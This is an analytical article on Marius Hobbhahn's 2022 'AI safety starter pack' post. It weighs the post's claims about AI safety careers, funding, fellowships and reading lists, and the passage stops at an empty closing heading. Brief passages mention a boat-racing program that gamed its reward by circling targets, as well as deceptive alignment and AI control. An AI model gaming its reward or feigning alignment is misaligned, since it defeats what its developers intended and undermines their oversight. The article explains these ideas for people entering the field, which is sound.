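# Marius Hobbhahn's "AI safety starter pack" (2022)

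## The post, its author and AI safety in March 2022

*AI safety starter pack* (2022) is a short guide for people who want to begin working on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning in Tübingen, Germany, published it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 March 2022. He says near the top that he wrote it mainly for newcomers to the technical side of the field, though people heading for governance might still find it helpful. In a later round-up of his own writing, he called it a "5-minute overview" for everyone who wants to start. The narrower description fits the contents better, since his list includes no course or reading list on governance.

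AI safety here means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, a reading list by the researcher Victoria Krakovna (2016), gives a small example of the problem, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the program for its score, which was a poor measure of what they wanted. The program went in circles, hitting the same targets, because that scored more points than racing.

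Technical AI safety is research and engineering on the AI systems themselves. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Field-building is work to increase the number and skill of the people in a field and to organise them better. A guide for beginners is a small example of field-building.

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them regard AI as one of the largest risks to humanity. Readers vote posts up or down, and a post's net score is called karma. A strong vote counts for more than an ordinary one, and its weight grows with the voter's own karma. For example, one ordinary upvote, three strong upvotes worth two points each and one ordinary downvote give a post six karma from five voters.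 Karma does not measure how many people read a post or acted on it, because readers who don't vote don't affect the score.

Stafforini's online bibliography gives the EA Forum as the post's venue and 28 March 2022 as its date. Authors often publish the same piece there and on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI with many of the same readers, but LessWrong's archive for that day does not list the post.

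### Hobbhahn in early 2022

Hobbhahn came to AI safety from machine learning, so he already had the technical training that many of his readers would still have to acquire. According to his CV, he took bachelor's degrees in cognitive science and computer science at the University of Tübingen, then a master's in machine learning, and in 2020 began a PhD under Philipp Hennig. His topic was how to make Bayesian machine learning fast and scalable. Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain a model's predictions are, but they tend to need a lot of computation. In an interview for the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he recalled going to all the talks and seminars he could and having easy access to professors and other researchers.

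He had also begun to publish on where AI was heading. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim, Ho et al., 2022), which he co-authored, appeared in February 2022, a month before the guide. It compiled a dataset of how much computation it took to train 123 milestone machine-learning systems. The paper used computation as a measurable proxy for progress in machine learning and tentatively divided the field's history into a period before deep learning, a deep-learning period and a period of very large models. People in AI safety draw on this kind of research when they ask how much time they have, though it does not in itself make any system safer.

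Hobbhahn got his first hands-on experience of AI safety at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers work in teams on safety projects. The announcement *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open* lists the camp's dates as January to May 2022, with about an hour of work on a normal weekday and seven on a weekend "sprint" day. Teams were to work on open problems that mentors proposed and supervised. The organisers wanted people who were convinced that AI safety mattered but did not yet trust themselves to choose a research question. Hobbhahn was in that year's group, so he was probably midway through the camp when he posted his guide.

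His project there, supervised by Beth Barnes, used a questionnaire and involved no machine learning. For *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe (2022) asked about 1,000 online workers in the United States about contested moral questions and ways for a society to settle them. They started from the problem that developers who want to align an AI system with "human values" have to say whose values they mean. The respondents disagreed sharply, as one would expect. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, while about 45% strongly disagreed.

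Yet on average respondents approved of setting policy by procedures such as democracy or a debate between well-meaning experts. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then asked them to imagine a much wiser future society in which the procedure led to a conclusion about abortion that opposed their own. Approval fell, but on balance it stayed positive for six of the seven procedures. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe concluded that the public might more readily accept an AI system aligned to a fair procedure than one aligned to any particular moral belief. They were right to call the evidence mild, since they never asked about AI directly and respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them.

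In a later comment on the EA Forum, Hobbhahn wrote that he had learned a good deal at the camp and that it had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. He had also taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course with discussion groups, designed by the researcher Richard Ngo. This was roughly all the experience he had. His CV lists no job in the field before June 2022, and Apollo Research, the safety organisation he now runs, dates from May 2023. He accurately described his own path in AI safety as "still very young", and he was slightly ahead of the readers he was writing for.

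Seven people gave Hobbhahn feedback on the draft, including Ngo, Rohin Shah and JJ Hepburn, who knew the field much better than he did. All three had also produced material that the guide recommends. Their involvement makes factual errors about that material less likely, but they were hardly independent judges of its quality.

### What a newcomer could already find

Hobbhahn said he wrote the post because there was plenty of good material, but people trying to enter the field often did not know about it. He based this on conversations with them but does not say how many people he talked to or who they were, so it is an impression rather than a finding. He was well placed to form that impression, since he had been involved in a reading group and was then involved in a camp for newcomers.

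Two weeks before the guide, Hobbhahn (2022) wrote in *There should be an AI safety project board* that the field had become "much more accessible" over the previous few years, and pointed to Ngo's course, a set of exercises and the camp. But he complained that newcomers had no way into projects because, in his experience, most collaborations began in private messages or in conversations at conferences. He proposed a public board where researchers could advertise projects along with the skills and hours each required. Reading material was already public, so a guide to it might be enough.

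There were also guides to the field, such as Krakovna's list, which first appeared in February 2016 and which she updated the following year. It begins with popular articles and talks on why AI might be dangerous, followed by overviews of the field and then 18 technical papers and posts under headings such as value learning (how a system can work out what people want) and interruptibility (how to design a system that lets people switch it off). A reader who worked through it would have learned what problems researchers were trying to solve, but Krakovna includes only one sentence, at the end, on how to become a researcher, with links to some guidelines and a syllabus.

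The syllabus came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and recommends work on AI risk. Its topic archive, *AI safety technical research*, also includes a March 2018 podcast interview on how to become an alignment researcher and a November 2018 guide for machine-learning engineers who wanted to move into safety. By 2022 these were several years old, and the field had changed a good deal.

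On 6 September 2021, del Castillo, Leong and Woods published *List of AI safety courses and resources*, which shared a spreadsheet they had made for internal use at Nonlinear, a new organisation working on alignment. They noted that there were many courses and reading lists. Of those they had looked into, they recommended Ngo's curriculum to beginners because it was shorter, more structured and broader than most of the others. They also mentioned a remote reading group for anyone who felt isolated during the pandemic. A commenter on the list added a long collection of reading lists on AI governance, and said they still knew of no standard textbook or online course on the subject. For someone who wanted to work on policy, that comment was more useful than most guides of the time, including Hobbhahn's.

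Two months later, Todd (2021) published the most thorough account of the career itself, *AI Safety researcher career review*, for 80,000 Hours. He set out a path that led to a post at one of the leading research centres and, eventually, to directing research there. He divided the technical jobs between researchers, who direct the programme, and engineers, who build the systems and do the analysis that the research requires. Aspiring researchers usually started with a PhD in machine learning at a good university, while aspiring engineers could instead take a master's degree or train in industry.

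Todd suggested that readers test their chances by asking whether they could get into one of the top five graduate schools in machine learning, though he did not make this a requirement. He also described people who had taken faster routes, such as Daniel Ziegler, who left a PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. Todd thought the field had plenty of money for talented researchers and mainly needed people able to use it. 80,000 Hours has since edited the review, as its links to later guides show, so some of its wording may have been different in March 2022.

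Compared with these guides, the starter pack contained little that was new. Hobbhahn copied its list of funders from Ngo's *Careers in AI safety*, and the reading he recommended was already public. He differed in how he combined the material and how little he asked of readers. Krakovna supplied papers, del Castillo and his co-authors supplied courses, and Todd described a career that for most researchers would begin with years of graduate school. Hobbhahn wrote for people who had not yet decided to do any of this and might have a few hours a week to spare. He began with their reluctance, which the other guides did not address, and mixed the reading with things to do, such as joining a group, asking for advice or writing up a paper for a forum. The post took a few minutes to read, and readers could then go on to the longer guides.

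### The three parts of the post

The post opens with "Motivation & mental bottlenecks", where Hobbhahn describes the vague thoughts that had kept him from starting sooner, gives three reasons why joining the field is easier than it looks, and offers practical tips such as finding company, building small habits and not trying to read everything. The second and longest part, "Resources", is an annotated list that now has 15 entries, the first five ordered roughly by how much background knowledge they require. It includes a book, a course, videos, podcasts, forums, group programmes and career advice, with a line or two on whom each suits. In the last part, "Funding", Hobbhahn lists eight grant programmes and scholarships and encourages readers to apply even if they doubt their chances.

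Hobbhahn promised to update the post regularly, and for some months he did. Two notes near the top now direct readers to more detailed guides by other people, one of which came out in June 2022. On 11 August 2022, he added an entry on the ML safety community, a group that offers courses and competitions in machine-learning safety, within hours of a commenter suggesting it. He probably also added the entry on a website of project ideas after publication, since he told a commenter on 31 March that no official place for such projects existed yet. The list of funders now marks the FTX Future Fund as closed "due to FTX debacle", a reference to the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

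## The case for starting now, and whether its premises hold

Hobbhahn's case for starting now rests on six claims scattered through the post. He thinks that hesitation holds newcomers back more than a lack of resources, and that the field should be about a thousand times larger. He also thinks that people can create new positions, that they can contribute without maths or coding, that they can do so soon, and that they have a good chance of getting paid for it. The claims are largely independent, so someone could have good reason to start reading this week even if paid work in the field were very hard to find.

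### Hesitation as the main obstacle

Hobbhahn describes three thoughts that slowed him down. AI safety seemed so important that he felt he was not up to it. He wanted to be fully focused and have a clear mind if he got involved, so he kept putting it off. The subject also seemed so abstract that he did not know where to begin. He says he never consciously held these beliefs, but they still kept him from doing more earlier.

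He offers four tips as a remedy. Newcomers should find other people to work with and ask them for help. They should build small habits, such as setting a daily alarm to check a forum, even if they only skim the headlines. They should not try to read everything, and they should go at their own pace. The tips fit the first two thoughts well, since someone waiting for a free month can skim headlines today. They fit the third less well, because a person who does not know where to start lacks information, at least in part, and a reading list helps with that more than encouragement does.

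Hobbhahn bases all this on his memory of his own experience. He was doing a PhD in machine learning and could easily talk to researchers, so it is not surprising that the obstacles he remembers were psychological. The only other evidence is a July 2022 comment from one reader, who said he had summarised all their own hesitations.

A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* (2024), gives a different picture. Twenty of the respondents hoped to work in AI safety and 17 already did. They rated 15 barriers from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentorship, at 3.03, and confusion about how much they still had to learn, at 2.72. Respondents on the technical path rated lack of mentorship highest, at 3.3. Difficulty getting career advice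 scored only 1.75, which suggests that existing guides and advisers already met much of the need for it.

About 83% of respondents also said they at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure while pursuing a career in AI safety. But the survey asked how often they felt this way, while it asked how much the other barriers got in the way, so the answers cannot show which mattered more. It also missed anyone whose hesitation had kept them out of the field altogether, the people Hobbhahn most wanted to reach. His claim may well be true of people who have not yet begun, but jobs and mentors look like the larger problem for those who have.

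### A thousand times more people

Hobbhahn's second claim is that if AI safety might be one of humanity's biggest problems, the field ought to have "at least 1000x" as many people as it did in 2022. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were doing technical work to reduce existential risks from AI, with a 90% confidence range of 76 to 536 full-time workers. Multiplying that range by 1,000 gives 76,000 to 536,000 people.

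Hobbhahn explained some of his reasoning eighteen months later, in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He argues that if alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which he says took 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which he says took 400,000, then a field of 100 to 500 full-time workers has to grow by about three orders of magnitude. His figures imply growth by a factor of 260 to 4,000, so a thousand is a fair middle value, but they don't support "at least" a thousand. The comparison is also loose, because most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, which have no obvious equivalent in alignment research.

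Even if the multiple is right, it only describes how many people the problem might deserve, which doesn't show that one more newcomer would be useful today. That depends on whether anyone can employ and train them, and on how quickly the value of extra people falls as others take the best projects. A hospital that needs a thousand more nurses can still only take as many trainees as its senior nurses can supervise.

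Hobbhahn responded to some of these objections in 2023. He agreed that mentorship was a huge bottleneck, but replied that every senior researcher was once a junior one and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors. He also addressed the view that a handful of exceptional people will do most of the valuable work, replying that nobody can reliably pick them out in advance and that the same argument would justify stopping at any size, whether 500 people or a million. These are good reasons to want a larger field, but they don't establish how fast it can grow.

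The AI safety field has grown much more slowly than Hobbhahn hoped. He wanted the number of people working in it to rise tenfold about every two years, because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. He found that the technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, it takes twelve years to grow tenfold.

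McAleese's count is rough. Commenters pointed out that he had missed academics and Chinese institutes that do safety work under other names, and he agreed that he was really counting people at AI safety organisations. Other errors inflate the count, such as listing Apart Research twice. But the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that the field is far smaller than Hobbhahn had in mind.

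### Creating a position

Hobbhahn tells readers that the right position for them might not exist yet but probably will, "possibly by your own creation". He soon became an example of this. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he recalls applying for several full-time jobs in 2022. He expected to find a position easily because he was doing a PhD in machine learning, had read a lot about AI safety and kept hearing that the field needed researchers. It wasn't easy, and each rejection disappointed him.

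By then he had settled on studying how to detect deceptive alignment by experiment. A system is deceptively aligned if it only appears to share its developers' goals. He decided to work on this whether or not anyone hired him, and he founded Apollo Research in 2023 because nobody else was working on exactly what he thought most important. So the prediction came true for Hobbhahn, and Apollo then created positions for other people. McAleese lists it with 19 staff in 2025.

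But his route was more selective than the guide suggests. Before founding Apollo, he had also been through MATS, a competitive full-time programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. People whose new organisations fail are also less likely to write about it, so we can't infer much about the odds from one success.

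In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn wrote that it usually makes more sense to join an existing organisation than to found one, and that he was biased because he had just started his own. But he argued that circumstances were unusual because so many capable people could not find a position. From Apollo's first hiring round and what he had seen elsewhere, he guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as positions. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one included people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method for either estimate.

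A programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, replied that the funder wanted to spend more in the area. But she warned that readers of the post who tried to start an organisation would not necessarily find it easy to raise money.

The field was therefore turning away many good applicants even though it needed a thousand times more people. Both can be true because the need depends on the size of the problem, while the number of jobs depends on budgets and managers. A newcomer who reads only the thousandfold figure will expect to be in demand, as Hobbhahn did.

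### Contributing without maths, and contributing soon

Hobbhahn writes that AI safety also needs social scientists, community builders and people in governance, and that newcomers can contribute without being good at maths or coding. This is right about the field as a whole, since almost half of the people McAleese counted do non-technical work. But Hobbhahn wrote the guide mainly for technical newcomers, and telling them they don't need maths or coding is poor advice. 80,000 Hours says that technical researchers need a strong quantitative background and will probably need to program.

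Hobbhahn's own AI Safety Camp project, the survey on moral questions, partly supports his claim that newcomers can contribute quickly. It produced a result in a few months of part-time work, but he had years of training in statistics and an experienced supervisor.

The guide says that there is plenty of "low-hanging fruit" and that readers can usually find small online projects throughout the year. Two days after publication, a reader asked, "Where?" Hobbhahn answered that there was no official place yet, and suggested asking in a Slack group and at conferences who was looking for help. He had complained about the lack of such a place two weeks before the guide, when he proposed a public project board. In June 2022 another commenter pointed to AI Safety Ideas, a new website roughly like the board he had proposed, and the guide now links to it. The site made it easier to find an idea, but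 newcomers still needed someone to give feedback on their work.

Small projects also help employers judge applicants, which Hobbhahn came to appreciate once he was hiring. In *Experiences and learnings*, he compares two applicants with the same education, one of whom has also spent three months on a relevant project and published the code. He can judge the applicant with the project far better, and that applicant has also found out whether they enjoy the work. When organisations approached Hobbhahn about jobs or projects, they almost always mentioned one of his blog posts. A first project can therefore be worth doing even if it adds little to the field's knowledge.

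The AI Safety Camp was the guide's main example of a quick way into the field, and it nearly closed. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, announced that they were running the ninth camp without funding and would not run a tenth unless they found some. Hobbhahn defended the camp in a comment, saying he thought it had less impact than MATS and produced weaker projects, but was about 50 times cheaper. It also suited people who wanted to test their fit before committing, because it was online and part-time. He added that he had not researched this.

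Another commenter doubted that MATS costs 50 times as much as the camp. An early estimate put the camp's cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, and 50 times that would be $600,000 to $1.5 million per researcher from MATS. Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant, which is much lower because most participants do not become researchers. The ratio is plausible if so, but it doesn't show which programme achieves more per dollar.

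In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one critic thought there was a good chance that funders had sound reasons for not funding the camp. Linsefors replied that the camp deliberately accepted people whom selective programmes overlook, and that some of them later got into MATS. A former participant who had donated €5,000 said that about four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, had attended a camp. These accounts don't show what those people would have done without the camp. The camp survived, and according to the fundraising page for its 11th edition, alumni have founded ten organisations.

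### Money and places

Hobbhahn tells readers who want to contribute more seriously that there is "a good chance" of funding and that they should have a low bar for applying. He lists eight sources:

- three Open Philanthropy programmes, for undergraduates, people early in their careers and PhD students
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- the FTX Future Fund
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund
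- grants from the Future of Life Institute

The FTX Future Fund collapsed within eight months of the guide's publication. By September 2023, Hobbhahn thought funding for independent research was quite hard to get. In a comment around then, he said money seemed tight to him and to many people he spoke to, even though large funders kept telling him AI safety was their top priority. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that the fund was now short of money, but had earlier lacked good applications and staff to assess them. The guide's optimism fit the spring of 2022 but was out of date by the end of that year.

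In 2026, much of the money for beginners comes with a place on a fellowship, so for many newcomers funding depends on getting a place. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside safety researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Grants for people changing career still exist, but one person who made the switch called them opaque and hard to navigate from outside, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026).

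Few applicants get into AI safety fellowships. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened out the weakest tenth and helped to score the rest, after which 804 people could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, 5.7% of all applicants. When MATS first took open applications, in summer 2022, it accepted about a third. Pivotal, which runs a similar fellowship, puts acceptance rates at such programmes between 1% and 5%.

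Applying can be worthwhile even when the odds are low. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal offers a calculator that weighs the chance and value of success against the time an application takes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors, and getting no offer. If an applicant values an hour at $50, those 22 hours are worth $1,100. With an 8% chance of success, the rate yeedrag had heard for that round, applying is worthwhile if a place is worth more than $13,750. The stipend alone is about $11,500, so applying would be worthwhile for many people whose own chance is close to the average. An applicant with no relevant experience has a much lower chance, and might do more good by spending the 22 hours on a small project.

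Hobbhahn also wrote that even a rejection helps because it provides feedback, but in practice it often provides very little. Seven people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* called the lack of feedback one of the things the field could most improve, and many candidates never learn why they failed. In 2023 Hobbhahn suggested that someone rejected without an interview clearly wasn't ready and should build skills for about six months. A commenter who selects people for MATS disagreed, saying that he found CVs a very noisy guide and often accepted people who looked mediocre on paper but had done well on a ten-hour task.

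This has led some people to ask whether the field overstates its need for talent. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Several interviewees saw a mismatch between the field's stated need for more people and posts that stay empty for months despite hundreds of applications. One organisation had 670 applications for a single job. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so the sample probably over-represents frustrated candidates. But hiring managers also described receiving large numbers of applications, and one said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified to go further.

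A common reply is that newcomers crowd into research while organisations struggle to find managers, operations staff and field-builders. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI safety* gives this some support. It found that leadership posts most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills mattered little for these posts. However, the job with 670 applicants was a "special projects" position, not a research one. Employers seem to be short of people with both experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, which beginners don't yet have.

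*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes how one person found a way to be useful without a research job. They ran user research and redesigned the events page for one AI safety website, and rebuilt another organisation's site. They did both projects as a volunteer and lived on commercial work in the meantime.

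## The reading list and the promise of a year's part-time study

Hobbhahn gives a reading list to people who have got past their hesitation. He claims that someone who studies the material for two to three hours a week will have a good understanding of the AI safety landscape within a year. People who already know machine learning can get there in about three months.

### What is on the list

Hobbhahn ordered five entries by required background. The first is *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian's book introducing alignment to general readers. In the second, *AI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues step by step that AI systems more capable than people might end up outside human control. The third is the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarised new research, and it gives a sense of what people in the field are working on. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) is fourth, and Rob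 Miles's YouTube videos, which explain individual problems in alignment, are fifth.

The list is only loosely ordered. Hobbhahn warns that the newsletter can contain technical jargon, yet he puts it two places above the videos. Miles says the videos require no background, though Hobbhahn suspects that some do. 80,000 Hours recommends them to people who know little machine learning, so a complete beginner would probably do better to watch a few before reading the newsletter.

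Hobbhahn thinks anyone who does only one thing on the list should do AGISF. Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) describes the round of the course that ran from January to March 2022. Groups of four to six people met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week to discuss the readings. After an optional week introducing machine learning, they studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, why its goals might differ from ours, and how that could end in catastrophe. They then studied possible remedies, such as training a system on human feedback or splitting a hard task into parts that people can check. One week covered interpretability and mathematical theories of AI agents, and another covered governance. Participants finished with a project of their own.

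Hobbhahn found the other ten entries harder to order, but they fall into a few groups:

- **Forums:** the EA Forum, LessWrong and the more technical Alignment Forum, where he advises people to read only the posts that interest them.
- **Podcasts:** six episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast, including interviews with the researchers Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, and AXRP, a more technical podcast about AI risk research.
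- **Courses and programmes:** the AI Safety Camp and the ML safety community.
- **Career advice:** coaching from a group called AI Safety Support, a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, and an essay and a podcast episode for engineers.
- **Communities and projects:** chat groups, and the AI Safety Ideas website.
- **Writing:** posts for the forums, where he thinks a good summary of a relevant paper is already valuable.

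### How far a year of reading goes

Two to three hours a week comes to 104 to 156 hours over a year, or 26 to 39 hours over three months. The three-month figure is close to the time AGISF takes. In his late-2022 version of the curriculum, Ngo asked participants for about two hours of preparation a week on top of the discussion, which makes 28 hours over eight weeks. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, from the course's organisers (now called BlueDot Impact), gives a similar figure for the round that began in February 2023: around four hours a week, or 32 hours before the final project. So three months at Hobbhahn's pace is enough for one round of the course, which is also the example he gives.

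Someone who has finished it should be able to explain the main arguments for AI risk, say what each major line of research is meant to fix, and draw some distinctions that outsiders miss. For example, the boat-racing program that went in circles had a badly chosen reward, but other systems learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, which calls for a different remedy. Ngo set an exercise on this distinction. About 30 hours seems enough to learn this much, at least for people who do the exercises, and it's fair to call the result a good understanding of the landscape.

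The one-year figure is harder to check, because Hobbhahn doesn't explain what people without machine learning should do with the extra 78 to 117 hours. Presumably they should learn machine learning, the only difference he mentions between the two groups. But nothing on his list teaches it from the beginning, apart from AGISF's optional first week. The ML safety community's introductory course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, was added later but doesn't do so either. It takes at least five hours a week for eight weeks, according to *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, and participants must already be familiar with deep learning. A beginner could easily spend the year on the book, the videos and the podcasts and still struggle with most technical papers.

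The estimate also leaves out the skills that research requires. Ngo writes that his curriculum doesn't aim to teach programming or machine learning, and he refers people to other courses for those. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers may need several years to build up their skills. It quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind, which would probably interview a research engineering candidate who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. At that pace, reproducing one paper would take more hours than Hobbhahn's year of part-time study.

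ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches the engineering side of AI safety research, takes about a month full-time. Participants work through programming notebooks, most of them meant to take a day. A commenter on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* estimated that a disciplined person who spent one day every two weeks on the notebooks would need most of a year to finish them.

Research taste, the ability to pick questions worth studying, takes longer to acquire. MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) estimates that people who leave a job to move into AI safety full-time typically need a year or more.

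None of this contradicts Hobbhahn, who promised only an understanding of the landscape. But he was writing for people who want to do technical work, and they could easily assume that a year of reading would prepare them for it.

### What researchers recommended to newcomers

Ngo, Shah and Hepburn all had a stake in the list and commented on the draft. So did Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp, and Alex Lawsen, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours.

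A survey from a few months later offers a more independent check. In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, asked people about 24 alignment resources. Ninety-nine people rated the ones they had spent more than half an hour on, and 30 respondents said they were paid to do technical alignment research. Filan asked how useful they had found each resource and how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field who had not read widely. Answers to the second question ranged from 0 (at most a 20% chance) to 4 (at least 80%). The table shows the five resources that paid researchers rated highest for newcomers, along with the ratings from people trying to enter the field.

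| Resource | Paid researchers | People trying to enter |
|---|---|---|
| AGISF | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Rob Miles's videos | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 3.13 | 2.6 or lower |
| AI Safety Camp | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All five are on Hobbhahn's list, although he included only seven of the 24 resources in the survey. Both groups also agreed with him about AGISF. Paid researchers rated Filan's own podcast, AXRP, 1.9 for newcomers but 3.3 for their peers, which fits Hobbhahn's remark that it is more technical.

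This is good evidence that Hobbhahn picked well from what was available, though the exact ranking means little. The standard errors run from 0.2 to 0.5, so the researchers' ratings don't clearly separate the lower four resources. Filan also recruited respondents from the community that produced these resources, and some may have recommended AGISF because everyone around them did. Filan did not ask about Ngo's *AI safety from first principles* or the forums as a whole, so his survey is not evidence for or against including them on the list.

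The survey is not evidence for the time estimate. Filan did not ask how many hours people had studied or test what they had learned, and people could rate Miles's videos whether they had watched 40 minutes of them or all of them.

The ratings also point to a gap in the list. Two people trying to enter the field had attended the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a practical course run by Redwood Research, and both gave it the top score as a recommendation. Two ratings are weak evidence, but Hobbhahn's list had no practical course of this kind when he published it. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* stated that no existing course introduced students to empirical safety research based on machine learning.

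### Readers heading for governance

The only structured material on Hobbhahn's list for people interested in governance is one week of AGISF, with four readings that take about two hours in total.

Hobbhahn could have added a line to the guide about the governance curriculum that the AGISF organisers had also released by the end of November 2021. *AI Governance Course* describes an 11-week online programme with readings, discussions, talks and a final project. The programme took two to four hours a week, close to the pace he had in mind.

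Even a good reading list would have only partly prepared these readers. The people MATS Research interviewed complained that many technically strong candidates did not know how government institutions work, for example which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. A reader can look up some of this, but MATS Research concluded that much of the rest, such as political timing and how to build relationships across parties, comes only from experience in government. It held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so this finding is weaker than the one on research taste. For the reading, BlueDot Impact now runs a separate 25-hour governance course.

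### How the list has aged

Hobbhahn made most of his updates to the post in 2022. On 10 October 2023, a reader commented that the link to AGISF was broken and that, after a lot of searching, they suspected the website was down. This was the most important link on the list, because Hobbhahn recommended AGISF above everything else. Another reader suggested a new address within an hour. Hobbhahn, who was running Apollo Research by then, did not reply.

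The course continued under BlueDot Impact. Its current successor, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants still read the material and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. They now also study evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Neither topic had its own week in early 2022. A student group at MIT still uses the old name for a reading group, which in summer 2026 ran for eight weeks with no work between meetings, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

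*Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a list of 67 resources that 80,000 Hours' advisers often recommend, includes AGISF's successor but none of the other resources in Hobbhahn's top five. The advisers suggest Ngo's later paper, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, instead of his earlier essay. For keeping up with the field, they recommend the Alignment Forum and several newer newsletters. Christian's book and Miles's videos are missing, though 80,000 Hours still recommends the videos in its career review. Several of Hobbhahn's less prominent choices have lasted better, including both podcasts and the essay for engineers.

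The two lists differ most in how much practical work they offer. The 80,000 Hours list includes courses on building neural networks, ten fellowships and collections of open problems, one of which is Hobbhahn's own later list of more than 100 projects on evaluations. It is the better guide for someone who has already decided to do technical work. But it gives no time estimates and doesn't pick out one starting point, so a hesitant beginner may still be better off with Hobbhahn's advice to take one course and ignore most of the rest.

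*Roadmap* does put things in order, dividing the route to a research job into four levels. BlueDot's courses are only the first level, followed by ARENA and similar training, part-time fellowships such as the AI Safety Camp, and full-time paid ones such as MATS. Based on anecdotal evidence, *Roadmap* suggests that the typical person accepted at the fourth level has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or has done something comparable.

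### Coding agents

80,000 Hours attributes none of the changes in its list to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, but BlueDot Impact does give different advice because of them. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells people on a 30-hour project to let AI write all their code and spend the time they save on choosing experiments, interpreting surprising results and writing up what they find. It also tells them to check that the code does what they intended by asking the model to summarise it, then asking more questions until they are confident.

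This makes Hobbhahn's time budget look more useful than it did in 2022. Someone with 104 to 156 hours could take BlueDot's 30-hour course, then do a 30-hour project, and still have 44 to 96 hours for learning to program. They would need some of those hours, because BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* recommends a project to people who can already complete a simple coding task on their own.

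BlueDot's advice is weakest on checking, because a beginner who questions the model until they feel confident may feel confident too soon. MATS Research heard in interviews that experienced engineers get far more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically and someone has to rewrite it later. Poor checking matters less in a short practice project than in a job. But the organisations interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, and MATS Research concluded that automation may raise the bar for newcomers. Some employers and fellowships also still test whether applicants can program unaided. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises people applying to ARENA or MATS to practise for coding interviews, where they must write good code without a language model.

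## Who passed the guide on, and what that shows

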